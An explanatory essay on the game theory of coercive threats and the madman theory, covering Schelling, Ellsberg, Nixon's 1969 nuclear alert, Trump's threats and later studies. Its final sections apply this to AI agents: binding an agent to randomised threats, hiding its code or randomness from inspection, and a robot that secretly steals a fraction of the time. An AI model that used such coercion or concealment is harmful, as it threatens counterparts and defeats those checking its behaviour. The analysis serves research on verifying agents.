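Suppose the leader of one state demands a province from another and threatens war if it refuses. The target would lose 10 by giving up the province, and each side would lose 100 in a war. If the target refuses, the leader can back down and lose nothing or fight and lose 100. A leader who weighs these losses will back down, and a target that models the leader correctly knows this and refuses. The economist Thomas Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that such a threat is meant to prevent the refusal, not to avenge it. Once the target has refused, the leader has no reason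 to go ahead.

Daniel Ellsberg's March 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, or stake something he will lose if he backs down. He can make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do. Or he can appear irrational, perhaps by being so.

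The target may have reason to concede even if it isn't certain that war will follow. Its expected loss from refusing is 100 times the probability of war, so it should concede once that probability is above 10 percent. Ellsberg (1960) calls a threshold of this kind the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, where he calculates how likely an American nuclear attack would have to seem before the Soviet Union preferred to strike first.

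A leader can push the target's estimate above 10 percent in two ways. Schelling's method is to create a real danger that war will break out whether or not the leader wants it, so the outcome is uncertain even if the target knows the leader's type. Ellsberg analysed a second method, which is to make the target doubt that the leader is sane and so leave it uncertain about the leader's type.

### Leaving the outcome to chance

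A leader gains little by announcing that he may or may not attack. Schelling points out that this admits the choice is still his, and the target can guess what he will choose. The uncertainty has to come from something he doesn't fully control. If one of two people in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat might capsize by accident.

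Schelling's purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. On certain results, the box sets off a total war. Its owner shows the other side that he can't stop it and that it will run until they meet his demands.

Suppose the wheel instead spins once a week, with a 2 percent chance each time of starting the war. The risk from each spin is well below the target's threshold of 10 percent, but the cumulative risk passes 11 percent by the sixth week. Since the box will run until the target concedes, waiting only adds to the danger, and the target does best to give in at once.

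The leader bears the same risk, which limits how dangerous the box can be. Suppose the province is worth 10 to him and the target needs a week to hand it over. With a weekly risk of 2 percent, starting the box is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 to him on average. With a weekly risk of 10 percent, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so he would be better off not starting it, even if he knew the target would give in immediately. Schelling concludes that when a threat begins to take effect as soon as someone makes it, a small risk works better than a large one.

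Schelling argued that crises produce a similar risk, although no government owns such a box. Forces on high alert are more likely to react to a false alarm, and a small war may grow through misunderstandings. Even a responsible government can't say exactly what it would do, because its decision may depend on who is present, which studies are ready and what officials do on delegated authority. Schelling therefore thought that Western troops in Europe might deter a Soviet attack even if they were likely to lose, since any fighting would raise the risk of a much larger war. He pictured the brink of war as a slope where people can slip despite their best efforts, rather than a cliff from which they would have to jump.

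If the target ignores such a threat and no war follows, the threat is still credible, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette gives a person no reason to think the next will be safer.

The method is weaker when the leader can end the danger himself, because the target may hold out, hoping he will lose his nerve. If the target expects him to switch off the 2 percent box after three weeks, it faces a total risk of only about 6 percent and will refuse. Schelling calls this a war of nerves. The outcome depends on how much risk each side will accept, which is private information, so a modeler who could infer the leader's limit would know in advance whether to hold out.

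### Seeming mad

Later in March 1959, Ellsberg gave a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness". *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) describes its argument that a blackmailer who threatens a very costly war is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice to American leaders. The idea is now called the madman theory, after a phrase that President Richard Nixon reportedly used for his own attempt to frighten North Vietnam.

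Ellsberg distinguished two forms of madness. One is unpredictability, where the victim thinks there is at least a 1 percent chance that the blackmailer will take any given action. A 1 percent chance of war would not be enough to win the province, but it would be if the victim stood to lose more than 1,000, as it might in a nuclear war. The other is having abnormal payoffs. A leader who doesn't mind the losses of war, or who will accept nothing short of total victory, may be consistent and easy to predict once the victim knows what he wants. But the victim can't tell beforehand whether it faces such a leader or an ordinary one.

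Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked with Ellsberg at the RAND Corporation, wrote about "the rationality of irrationality", the idea that a rational person may gain by arranging to act irrationally, or by seeming likely to. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), he suggested that looking a little crazy might induce an adversary to stand down. He later illustrated the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A skilful player gets into the car drunk, wears dark glasses and, once the car is moving fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. The drink and the glasses make the other driver doubt the player's judgment. Throwing away the wheel works differently, because even a driver known to be sane can no longer swerve.

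The dispute over the province shows how convincing an act of madness has to be. Here, "mad" means only that a leader will certainly carry out the threat if the target refuses, and "sane" means that he never will. If the target initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the leader is mad, it would lose 2 on average by refusing and 10 by conceding, so it refuses.

Now the leader does something wild, such as walking out of a summit and putting his bombers on alert. Suppose every mad leader would do this and 20 percent of sane ones would do it for show. Out of 1,000 leaders, all 20 mad ones and 196 of the 980 sane ones would perform the act, so the chance that a leader who performs it is mad is 20/216, or 9.3 percent. The target now thinks the leader is more than four times as likely to be mad as it did before, but it still refuses.

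If only 15 percent of sane leaders pretend to be mad, there are 147 pretenders alongside the 20 mad leaders. A leader who acts mad then has a 20/167, or 12 percent, chance of being mad, and the target concedes. The tactic stops working when more than about 18.4 percent of sane leaders use it, because each one who copies it makes it less convincing for the others.

This leads to another equilibrium in mixed strategies. Suppose the wild act lowers a sane leader's payoff by 3, perhaps because it alarms his allies, while winning the province raises it by 10. If the target always conceded after the act, every sane leader would perform it, and the target would stop believing it. If the target never conceded, only mad leaders would perform it, so the target ought to concede. In equilibrium, sane leaders perform the act 18.4 percent of the time, which leaves the target indifferent between conceding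 and refusing, and the target concedes after 30 percent of such acts. A sane leader then gains 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0 on average, so he does no better than if he had never pretended. The target still refuses 70 percent of the time, which leads to war when the leader really is mad.

Pretending to be crazy can also lead to war between two rational leaders. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, model a dispute in which leaders may be "crazy", meaning that they always behave aggressively even when it harms them. If both leaders know that both are rational, and each knows that the other knows it, the only equilibrium is peace. If each thinks the other might be crazy, a rational leader may behave aggressively to seem crazy, and two rational leaders sometimes end up in a limited war. As in Fearon's account, war results from private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it.

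### The target must also expect peace if it gives in

So far the target has been able to avoid war by conceding, but a leader mad enough to fight over the province may also attack after he receives it. Schelling notes that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare him if he complies. McManus (2025) argues in *Crazy Like a Fox?* that a reputation for madness makes threats more credible but also makes it harder to commit to peace, a difficulty political scientists call the assurance problem.

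Suppose a mad leader attacks 20 percent of the time even after a concession. The target still believes there is a 12 percent chance the leader is mad. If it refuses, it loses 0.12 × 100 = 12 on average. If it concedes, it loses 10 for the province, plus 0.12 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.4 for the risk that the leader attacks anyway, or 12.4 in all. The target therefore now refuses.

Conceding prevents only 80 percent of the wars that a mad leader would start, so it lowers the probability of war by 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points. But the target needs a reduction of more than 10 points to make up for losing the province. The table shows how likely the target must think it is that the leader is mad before it will concede, and how common the wild act can be among sane leaders before the act stops producing that belief.

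| Chance that a mad leader attacks after a concession | Belief in madness above which the target concedes | Share of sane leaders performing the act at which it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% or more | No belief is high enough | The act never works |

McManus argues that the assurance problem is worst for leaders with a very strong reputation for madness. In this example, a stronger belief that the leader is mad always makes conceding more attractive, as long as the chance of a later attack stays fixed below 90 percent. But a strong reputation can backfire if it also convinces the target that the leader would attack even after a concession. In her earlier article, McManus argues that leaders do best when others think they have extreme preferences only about the issue in dispute. A concession might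 well satisfy a leader who is obsessed with one province, but it offers little safety from one who is violent about everything.

Schelling's box does better here, because it stops when the target complies. The danger is that it may start a war before then, even if the target has already decided to give in. Schelling compares this to a watchdog that bites some people who aren't trespassing. If a fiercer dog is also more likely to bite innocent passers-by, its owner has to weigh that harm against the burglaries it prevents.

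### What a good modeler does to the tactic

A sane leader who acts mad relies on the target's inability to tell the difference. Suppose the target develops a test that identifies 90 percent of mad leaders and mistakes 10 percent of sane ones for mad. Assume again, for simplicity, that mad leaders never attack after a concession. Of the 1,000 leaders, 20 mad ones and 147 sane ones have performed the wild act, and the target conceded to all of them before it had the test.

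The test labels 18 of the mad leaders and about 15 of the sane ones as mad. A leader labelled mad is 55 percent likely to be mad, so the target concedes. Of the leaders labelled sane, about 132 are sane and 2 are mad. The chance that such a leader is mad is about 1.5 percent, so the target refuses, and nine out of ten pretenders no longer benefit from their act.

However, the two mad leaders whom the test misses go to war. Before the test existed, the target conceded to everyone who performed the act, so there were no wars, and it lost 167 × 10 = 1,670. It now loses about 330 from concessions and 200 from wars. The target is clearly better off with the test, but the two wars happen because it now refuses leaders to whom it would otherwise have conceded. With a perfect test, the target would concede to the 20 mad leaders and refuse everyone else, and there would again be no wars.

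A leader whose payoffs really are abnormal benefits when others model him accurately. The target can see that he would fight, so it concedes without his having to act wild, provided that he would leave it in peace afterwards. McManus describes a model by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff in which preferences evolve over generations. Evolution may favour "irrationally tough" types, who reject low offers even when fighting is worse for them, because their toughness wins them better bargains. The owner of an AI agent could try to train or program such preferences into it directly.

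An agent with ordinary preferences can keep the benefit by binding itself to be unpredictable. Suppose an AI agent is programmed to draw a random number if the target refuses its demand, and to attack with probability 11 percent. If the target can read the program and knows that nobody can change it afterwards, it doesn't need to wonder whether the agent is mad. It expects to lose 11 on average by refusing and 10 by conceding, so it concedes. This is Schelling's method with the chance built into the agent's policy, and the program can also rule out an attack after a concession.

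The draw has to stay hidden, as does the guard's choice of building. A target that could foresee the result would concede only in the 11 percent of cases where the agent was going to attack, and would safely refuse in the rest. The program must also carry out whatever the draw selects. If the owner can override it after a refusal, a good modeler will predict that he will, because he would lose 100 by attacking and nothing by backing down.

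The target can also bind itself, by running a program that never gives in to threats. A sensible agent that reads this program before committing itself won't make the threat, because it would gain nothing and run an 11 percent risk of war. But if each side binds itself before reading the other's program, they are like two of Kahn's drivers who have both thrown away their steering wheels. The target refuses, the agent makes its random draw, and there is an 11 percent chance of a war that neither wanted.

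## Nixon's use of the madman theory and the record since

When Richard Nixon became US president in January 1969, he wanted to end the Vietnam War quickly and on favourable terms. He hoped North Vietnam would make concessions if it feared what he might do. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in a 1978 memoir that Nixon had told him, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." In Haldeman's account, Nixon wanted his staff to spread the word that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Haldeman recalled Nixon predicting that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

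This account is one man's recollection, from a book published nine years later. But officials also wrote about the idea at the time, and the historians Burr and Kimball (2015) have collected many of the declassified documents. In March 1969, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggested making the Soviet Union worry that "we are losing our patience and may get out of control". Nixon believed the Soviets supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons and could push it to settle. In 1972, Kissinger told a Defense Department official that the president's strategy in several crises had been to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy.

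Nixon thought nuclear threats had worked before. He was vice president when the Korean War ended in 1953, and President Dwight Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China had been decisive. Eisenhower later said he had sent it through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister. Officials who searched the files in 1965 found no warning that specific. According to the secretary of state's notes, he told Nehru only that the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser" military effort if the talks failed. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to China's leader, Mao Zedong, so Nixon may have been trying to repeat a success that never happened.

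### Threats with a deadline

A week after taking office, Nixon met Kissinger and the heads of the Defense Department to discuss military moves that might "jar" the North Vietnamese at the peace talks in Paris. Military planners then drew up a list of actions, real or feigned, that would make North Vietnam's leaders fear much heavier attacks. The most extreme was to send experts in chemical, biological and radiological weapons to the Far East while a diplomat hinted at a "technical escalation" of the war. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Kissinger that the disadvantages impressed him more than the chance of progress, and Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous.

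The Nixon administration settled on a bluff. In May, the navy began practising laying mines from aircraft in the Philippines, so that North Vietnam would think the United States was about to close Haiphong, its main port. North Vietnam made no concessions, but two US Senate investigators noticed the exercises in August. They had learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to its base at Subic Bay. Officers assured them the training was routine.

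Nixon also issued an ultimatum. On 15 July, he asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to warn North Vietnam that without a settlement by 1 November he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force". In August, he told the president of Romania, who had contacts in Hanoi, that he didn't make idle threats. In late September, as they had arranged, he telephoned Kissinger while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, so that Kissinger could tell Dobrynin that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

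Much of this was ordinary coercion, with a demand, a deadline and a threat of force. The madman element was the suggestion that the force might have no limit. Sainteny's message added that Nixon would use "any means necessary".

### The Duck Hook plans

Officials backed the ultimatum with a plan for a real attack, which they called Duck Hook. The navy's first version, dated 20 July, was 50 pages long and covered only the mining of Haiphong, with one, two or three aircraft carriers. Kissinger and his aides decided that mining would not be enough and added bombing raids on cities and industry.

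In September, the planners considered using nuclear weapons. One paper included a "clean nuclear interdiction" of three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos. "Clean" probably meant using a small weapon that would produce little fallout. Another option was a nuclear attack on the two railway lines to China. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time that Nixon's White House put nuclear options on paper. The planning doesn't show that Nixon was ready to choose these options.

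Nixon had scheduled the attack for early November, between two national antiwar protests, one on 15 October and the other in mid-November. He worried that North Vietnam would think the first protest had provoked the attack, and that the attack would inflame the second. He asked Kissinger whether they could strike before 15 October. Kissinger replied that they could, but that it would confuse the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them". Although Nixon wanted to seem out of control, he still needed North Vietnam to trust his deadline, because it had no reason to meet the deadline if he might attack before it expired.

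On 8 October, Laird sent Nixon a long criticism of a parallel plan by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. He warned that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and kill many civilians. He also cited a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analysis that concluded North Vietnam could keep its economy going with reserves and overland imports. Nixon called off the attack that month, and the 1 November deadline passed without one.

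### The nuclear alert

Instead of attacking, Nixon ordered a secret worldwide alert of American forces, including nuclear forces. It ran from 13 to 30 October 1969 under the name "Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test". Bombers stopped their usual training flights and waited on the ground at higher readiness. Aircraft carriers and destroyers moved unexpectedly, and as many missile submarines as possible went to sea. American ships shadowed Soviet merchant vessels on their way to Haiphong. Between 27 and 30 October, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew long patrols over Alaska. The United States had not flown such patrols since January 1968, when a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland.

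Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert but hoped to hide it from the American public and allies. If anyone asked, press officers could say only that they did not comment on readiness tests. Commanders had instructions to take steps "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening, and they did not change the official alert level. A leader who wants to look mad usually does something alarming, but Nixon tried to frighten the Soviet government with measures his officials had chosen because they would not cause alarm.

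Burr and Kimball (2002) report in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* that the commanders of American forces around the world could only guess at the purpose of the 1969 nuclear alert. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, knew that the White House wanted to show the Soviet Union that the United States was preparing for any eventuality around 1 November, but he did not know what result would count as success. On 6 November, he wrote to Laird complaining that the test was hard to judge because its objectives were unknown. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the letter, in which Wheeler suggested that next time at least he, Laird and the senior commanders should know the goals.

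Keeping commanders uninformed added to the danger. The military had already scheduled its annual rehearsal for nuclear war, known as High Heels, for the same period as the alert. Intelligence officials feared that the Soviets might intercept a practice message calling for the use of nuclear weapons while real bombers stood ready and units kept radio silence. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so the Defense Department limited the rehearsal to officials in the Washington area.

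The White House did not have full control of the alert. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, found that officials resisted some of the president's orders, ignored others and carried out many only in part. Commanders also interpreted some orders more vigorously than necessary, in ways that suited their own organizations. A Soviet analyst who noticed the alert would therefore have seen a mixture of Nixon's intentions and the American military's habits, and could easily have mistaken one for the other.

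### What Moscow noticed

The Soviets noticed at least part of the alert. Wheeler reported on 22 October that the Soviet navy had spotted American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended continuing the exercise there so that the Soviets would keep noticing. Soviet ships in the Red Sea had reversed course the day before. The crew of a merchant ship, the *Svirsk*, saw an American destroyer following their ship, and a small drone from the destroyer filmed the crew watching.

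The Soviets could have noticed the ships without understanding the threat. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting of 20 October lists questions that Laird's staff prepared for him, including whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese were picking up the tests and whether the risks were manageable. A week later, the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern and no mention of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy. Burr and Kimball have found no evidence in the memoirs of Soviet officials that those officials knew of the alert.

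This evidence is incomplete, because most of what American intelligence learned about Soviet military reactions came from intercepted communications, and censors have blacked out large parts of the reports. Soviet leaders may have discussed the alert in records that remain closed. But Burr and Kimball conclude that, whatever Soviet leaders knew, the alert had no effect on Soviet policy towards Vietnam or on North Vietnam's position at the talks.

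### A warning about Vietnam or about China

Nixon may instead have ordered the alert to warn the Soviets against attacking China. The Soviet Union and China had fought on their border in March 1969, and American officials wondered that summer whether the Soviets would attack China's nuclear weapons facilities. A National Security Archive document collection (2001) traces these fears.

Kissinger later wrote in his memoirs that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to the Soviet threats against China. Nixon recalled in a 1985 interview that the United States had to let the Soviets know it would not tolerate an attack on China. State Department historians, who had full access to the classified record, also published intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering such an attack. The historians set out both explanations and concluded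 that the documents do not settle the matter.

The evidence from October 1969 itself mostly concerns Vietnam. On 17 October, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" going on to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. The instructions to Wheeler mentioned 1 November, a date that had no special meaning for China but was the date of Nixon's ultimatum to North Vietnam. The list of measures included following ships to Haiphong, and the White House filed intelligence on Soviet reactions with its Vietnam papers. Burr and Kimball conclude that the alert was about Vietnam, as do Sagan and Suri.

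The timing also counts against the Chinese explanation, though not decisively. China and the Soviet Union opened border talks in Beijing on 20 October, and the nuclear-armed flights over Alaska began a week later. But Nixon had ordered the alert before the talks opened, and he may have had both purposes in mind. Documents from the time better support the Vietnam explanation.

The uncertainty is a reason to doubt that the alert could have worked. Historians who can read the American files can't be sure what Nixon was demanding, so Soviet officials who saw only some ships and bombers could hardly have known how to comply.

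### Why the threats failed

Any danger the alert created did not help Nixon if the Soviets did not connect the alert with Vietnam. Schelling's box pressures its target because the target knows the box is running and how to stop it. Nixon's alert carried some risk of an accident, but it did not make clear that the risk existed or how to end it. Sagan and Suri say the alert "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous.

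Nixon may also have been threatening the wrong government. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* gives three possible reasons why Moscow showed no concern: the Soviets did not care, they had less influence over North Vietnam than Nixon believed, or they never noticed the alert. If they lacked the influence, even a convincing threat would have failed.

North Vietnam's leaders had reason to hold out because they wanted to keep their troops in the South and expected to improve their position by fighting. They could also see the size of the American protests, which made it harder to believe that Nixon was free to do whatever he liked. In a democracy, an opponent can often learn more from the people who constrain a leader than from guessing at the leader's state of mind, which is the focus of the madman theory.

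Repeated bluffs made the problem worse. In the dispute over the province, the target should concede if it thinks the chance of war is above 10 percent. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader carries out half of his threats, and that otherwise he always bluffs. It puts the chance of war at 15 percent and concedes. But if it has already seen him fail to carry out one threat, it lowers the 30 percent to about 18 percent and the chance of war to about 9 percent, so it refuses. After two empty threats, it puts the chance of war below 5 percent.

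Soviet officials seem to have reasoned much this way. Andrei Gromyko, then the foreign minister, recalled that the Americans "put forces on alert so often" that it was hard to know what it meant. Another Soviet diplomat, Aleksandr Kislov, said that Nixon regularly exaggerated his intentions. These recollections came years later, but they suggest that the Soviets had learned to discount Nixon's signals.

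An opponent could discount Nixon's threats too much. In 1969 he only pretended to prepare to mine Haiphong, but in May 1972 he did mine it. An opponent who had concluded from the earlier bluff that he would never do it would have been wrong.

CNA, an American research organisation, concludes that Soviet nuclear threats in 1969 forced China to negotiate over the Sino-Soviet border, which it calls a rare success. Because China's leaders believed the threats, they came to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and they left Beijing in mid-October. On 18 October, China put its small nuclear force on full alert. The assurance problem can therefore bring war closer even after a threat has won a concession.

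### Studies of other leaders

One failure can't show whether the madman theory works in general. Researchers have tried to answer that question with case studies, data on many leaders, and experiments.

In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus distinguishes kinds of madness that the theory usually treats as one. Others may think a leader calculates consequences but has extreme aims, or that he does not weigh consequences properly at all. They may see this in one dispute or in everything he does. As in Ellsberg's distinction, unpredictability is associated mainly with a failure to weigh consequences. McManus's cases are Adolf Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. She argues that a leader benefits most from being seen as having extreme aims in a single dispute.

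Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, fits this argument. Britain and France let him have it in 1938, partly because he seemed willing to fight for it and partly because he said it was his last territorial demand in Europe. He occupied Prague six months later. After that, Britain and France no longer believed a concession would satisfy him, and they declared war when he attacked Poland.

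A reputation for irrationality is not enough to make coercion succeed. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, thought that Khrushchev "could be expected to commit irrational acts", but the Soviet leader failed to force the Western powers out of Berlin. McManus notes in a 2025 article, *The Limits of Madman Theory*, that Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein, Gaddafi and Nixon all failed to win disputes in which they tried to coerce others.

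Four cases are too few to show how often an argument holds, and a researcher may remember the most colourful leaders. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus therefore used news reports to measure the reputations of many leaders and compared how they fared. A reputation for madness was bad for general deterrence, which means discouraging other states from starting a dispute. Once a crisis had begun, it was sometimes harmful but could help under certain conditions.

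This comparison is broader, but it can't fully separate a leader's reputation from his circumstances. Leaders whom the press calls mad may pick riskier fights or rule states that already have many enemies, so they might lose more often even if the reputation helped them. A leader may also acquire the reputation because he has won some alarming gambles.

Survey experiments avoid this difficulty. Researchers give people different versions of a story at random, so any average difference in their answers comes from the version they read. Joshua Schwartz ran five such experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) and found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, a more favourable result than most earlier studies had reached. But it also did the leader significant harm at home, where citizens disapproved of it.

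Those costs matter abroad too, because an adversary that knows the public will punish a leader for reckless behaviour has a reason to doubt that the behaviour will last. The antiwar protests had a similar effect on Nixon's threats in 1969. But the experiments' participants read a short story that tells them exactly what the leader did, and they have no army or intelligence service. The experiments therefore test whether perceived madness is persuasive once the message has arrived, but not how often it arrives in a real crisis.

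Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge focus on that earlier step in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020). They reviewed cases from before and during Donald Trump's first presidency and concluded that madman tactics typically fail to strengthen deterrence or win bargains. Some targets miss the message, and others receive it but don't believe it. A target that believes it may still refuse because of the assurance problem. Nixon's alert is an example of the first failure and probably the second.

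These results are compatible. Schwartz found that perceived madness can help, but Seitz and Talmadge found that real leaders struggle to create the right perception. McManus's findings suggest that the kind of madness matters and that a reputation for it can do harm before any crisis begins. None of these findings gives much support to unpredictability as a general policy.

### Trump's threats

Trump has used the tactic more openly than Nixon did. Nixon passed his warnings through intermediaries and kept the alert secret from the public. In 2017, the news site Axios reported that Trump had told his trade negotiators to warn South Korea that "this crazy guy will pull out of the deal". During the 2024 election campaign, Trump said that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would not blockade Taiwan because Xi knew Trump was crazy. *The Unpredictability Factor* (2021), by the political historian James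 Boys, compares the two presidents, and his book *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* traces the idea from Nixon to Trump.

McManus argues that a person who publicly explains that he is acting mad as a strategy defeats the purpose, because he gives others a reason to think he is sane. Jonathan Stevenson argued in the New York Times in 2017 that Nixon tried to suggest his enemies had pushed him too far, so they could expect him to calm down if they gave in. Trump gave North Korea no such reassurance, in Stevenson's view, because he made threats routinely.

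Those who think the approach works can point to several concessions. South Korea agreed in 2018 to revise its trade agreement with the United States. The same year, Turkey released Andrew Brunson, an American pastor, after Trump threatened its economy. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise their spending on defence and related security to 5 percent of national income by 2035. Trump had said repeatedly that he might not defend allies who spent too little.

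It is hard to tell how much unpredictability contributed to any of these outcomes, since an ordinary threat from a powerful country might have achieved as much. The United States could impose heavy costs on South Korea and Turkey whether or not its president seemed erratic, and the changes to the Korean agreement were modest. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave European governments a reason to rearm.

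Trump's dispute with Denmark over Greenland ended differently. He had refused to rule out force, and on 17 January 2026 he announced tariffs on eight European countries that had opposed his plan to acquire the island, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Stock markets fell, and European governments discussed retaliation. On 21 January, he ruled out force and withdrew the tariffs, saying that he and the head of NATO had agreed on the framework of a future deal. His supporters could count the talks about Arctic security as a gain, but Denmark did not agree to hand over the island he had demanded.

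Investors had already learned to expect such retreats. In May 2025, the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong used the phrase "Trump Always Chickens Out" to describe traders who bought shares when a tariff threat pushed prices down, expecting Trump to soften the threat soon. They formed this expectation even though they could not predict his next announcement. An opponent who does the same can wait for him to back down.

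This lesson does not apply to Iran. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Trump was asking it to give up enriching uranium. When reporters asked whether he would join the attack, he replied, "I may do it, I may not do it." He then said he would decide within two weeks, and American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites about two days later. The uncertainty may have helped conceal the timing of the raid, just as randomizing makes a particular action harder to predict. But it did not get Iran to accept his terms, which is why he used force.

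The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, after further threats and talks. On 7 April, Trump warned that a whole civilisation would die that night unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. Hours later, the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire. This is a better case for the madman theory, because the threat was extreme and a pause quickly followed. But by then the war had lasted more than five weeks, and both sides had other reasons to stop. Iran also had reason to take the threat seriously even if it thought Trump sane, because American bombing had shown that some of his threats were real.

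Commentators disagree about the longer-term effects. After the 2025 strikes, the political scientist Michael Desch told the BBC that Iran would probably become more determined to build a nuclear weapon. He expected its leaders to see Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, who lost power without nuclear weapons, as warnings and North Korea's Kim Jong Un as a model. No study has yet tested this prediction, but it follows the same reasoning as the assurance problem. A government that does not believe concessions will keep it safe has more reason to arm itself.

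An opponent who expects unpredictability cannot always ignore it. European governments had reason to think that Trump would withdraw a tariff, while Iran had reason to fear that he would bomb. Once each had seen enough of his behaviour, it could estimate the odds in its own case and was left with the ordinary risk that he would carry out the threat.

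## Hiding how one decides

Nixon's opponents had to infer how he made decisions from what he said and did. Someone dealing with an AI agent may be able to examine the decision procedure itself, by reading the agent's code or simulating it. They can test a copy in as many invented situations as they like, resetting its memory each time.

An owner can keep an agent's code secret so that others can't examine how it decides, or give the agent a hidden source of randomness so that examining the code reveals less. But people may refuse to deal with an agent they can't examine, and an owner who hides the agent's decision rule may find it harder to predict how others will respond.

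### What a simulation reveals

Researchers study this problem with simulation games, which are ordinary games with an extra option for one player. That player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn how the other will play, and then choose the best response. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) assumed that the simulator learns the other player's realized action, including the result of any random draw. In the 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues assumed that the simulator learns only the other player's policy.

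A rock-paper-scissors robot that chooses its moves at random is safe from an opponent who learns only its policy. Suppose instead that Bob owns three robots, each of which always plays a different move, and picks one at random to play against Alice. His move is just as unpredictable if Alice doesn't simulate the robot, but if she does, she learns which move it will play and can beat it. Randomness protects Bob from this kind of simulation only if the robot itself makes the random choice.

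Alice would usually have to read the code to learn the exact odds, because running a copy only samples its behaviour. If a robot cheats 1 percent of the time, she needs about 300 independent runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it cheat at least once. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by sampling to future work.

### A trust game

In the 2024 paper's main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment that will earn $40,000. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If she trusts it and it steals the money, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. If she refuses, neither gains or loses anything. Whenever Alice would trust the robot, Bob earns more by sending one that steals, so she refuses and they each miss the $20,000 they could have earned.

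Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn whether the robot will steal. If she always checked, Bob would always send an honest robot and she would earn 18. But if she knew the robot was honest, she would save the 2 by not checking, and Bob would then want to send a thief. So in equilibrium, both must be a little unpredictable.

Let d be the probability that Bob sends a thief. If Alice trusts blindly, she earns 20(1 − d) − 100d = 20 − 120d on average. If she simulates, she trusts only honest robots and earns 20(1 − d) − 2 = 18 − 20d. The two averages are equal when d is 2 percent. Bob gets 20 from an honest robot, or 100 from a thief that Alice doesn't check, so he is indifferent between sending one or the other when she skips the check one time in five. Alice then earns 17.6 on average and Bob earns 20, and both are much better off than if she had walked out.

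If the simulation cost 10 instead of 2, Bob would send a thief 10 percent of the time and Alice's average payoff would fall to 8. She would still check 80 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on Bob's payoffs. Lowering the cost of simulation therefore makes Bob more honest without making Alice check more often. If the cost rose above about 16.7, she would do better to walk out.

In 2023, Kovařík and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to a fixed action. If simulation reveals the action and is cheap enough, every such game, except some with tied payoffs, has a new equilibrium that is better for both players. The players may not reach it, because Alice won't pay 2 to simulate the robot if she is convinced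 that it is a thief.

### When the simulation reveals only the odds

Bob can also send a robot that uses a hidden random draw to cooperate 99 percent of the time and steal otherwise. If Alice's simulation reveals only these odds, she will still trust the robot, since she expects to gain 18.8 by trusting it and nothing by walking out. But if 99 percent is enough to win her trust, Bob has a reason to make the robot cooperate less often.

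| Chance that the robot cooperates | Alice's average if she simulates | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 20 |
| 95% | 12 | 24 |
| 90% | 6 | 28 |
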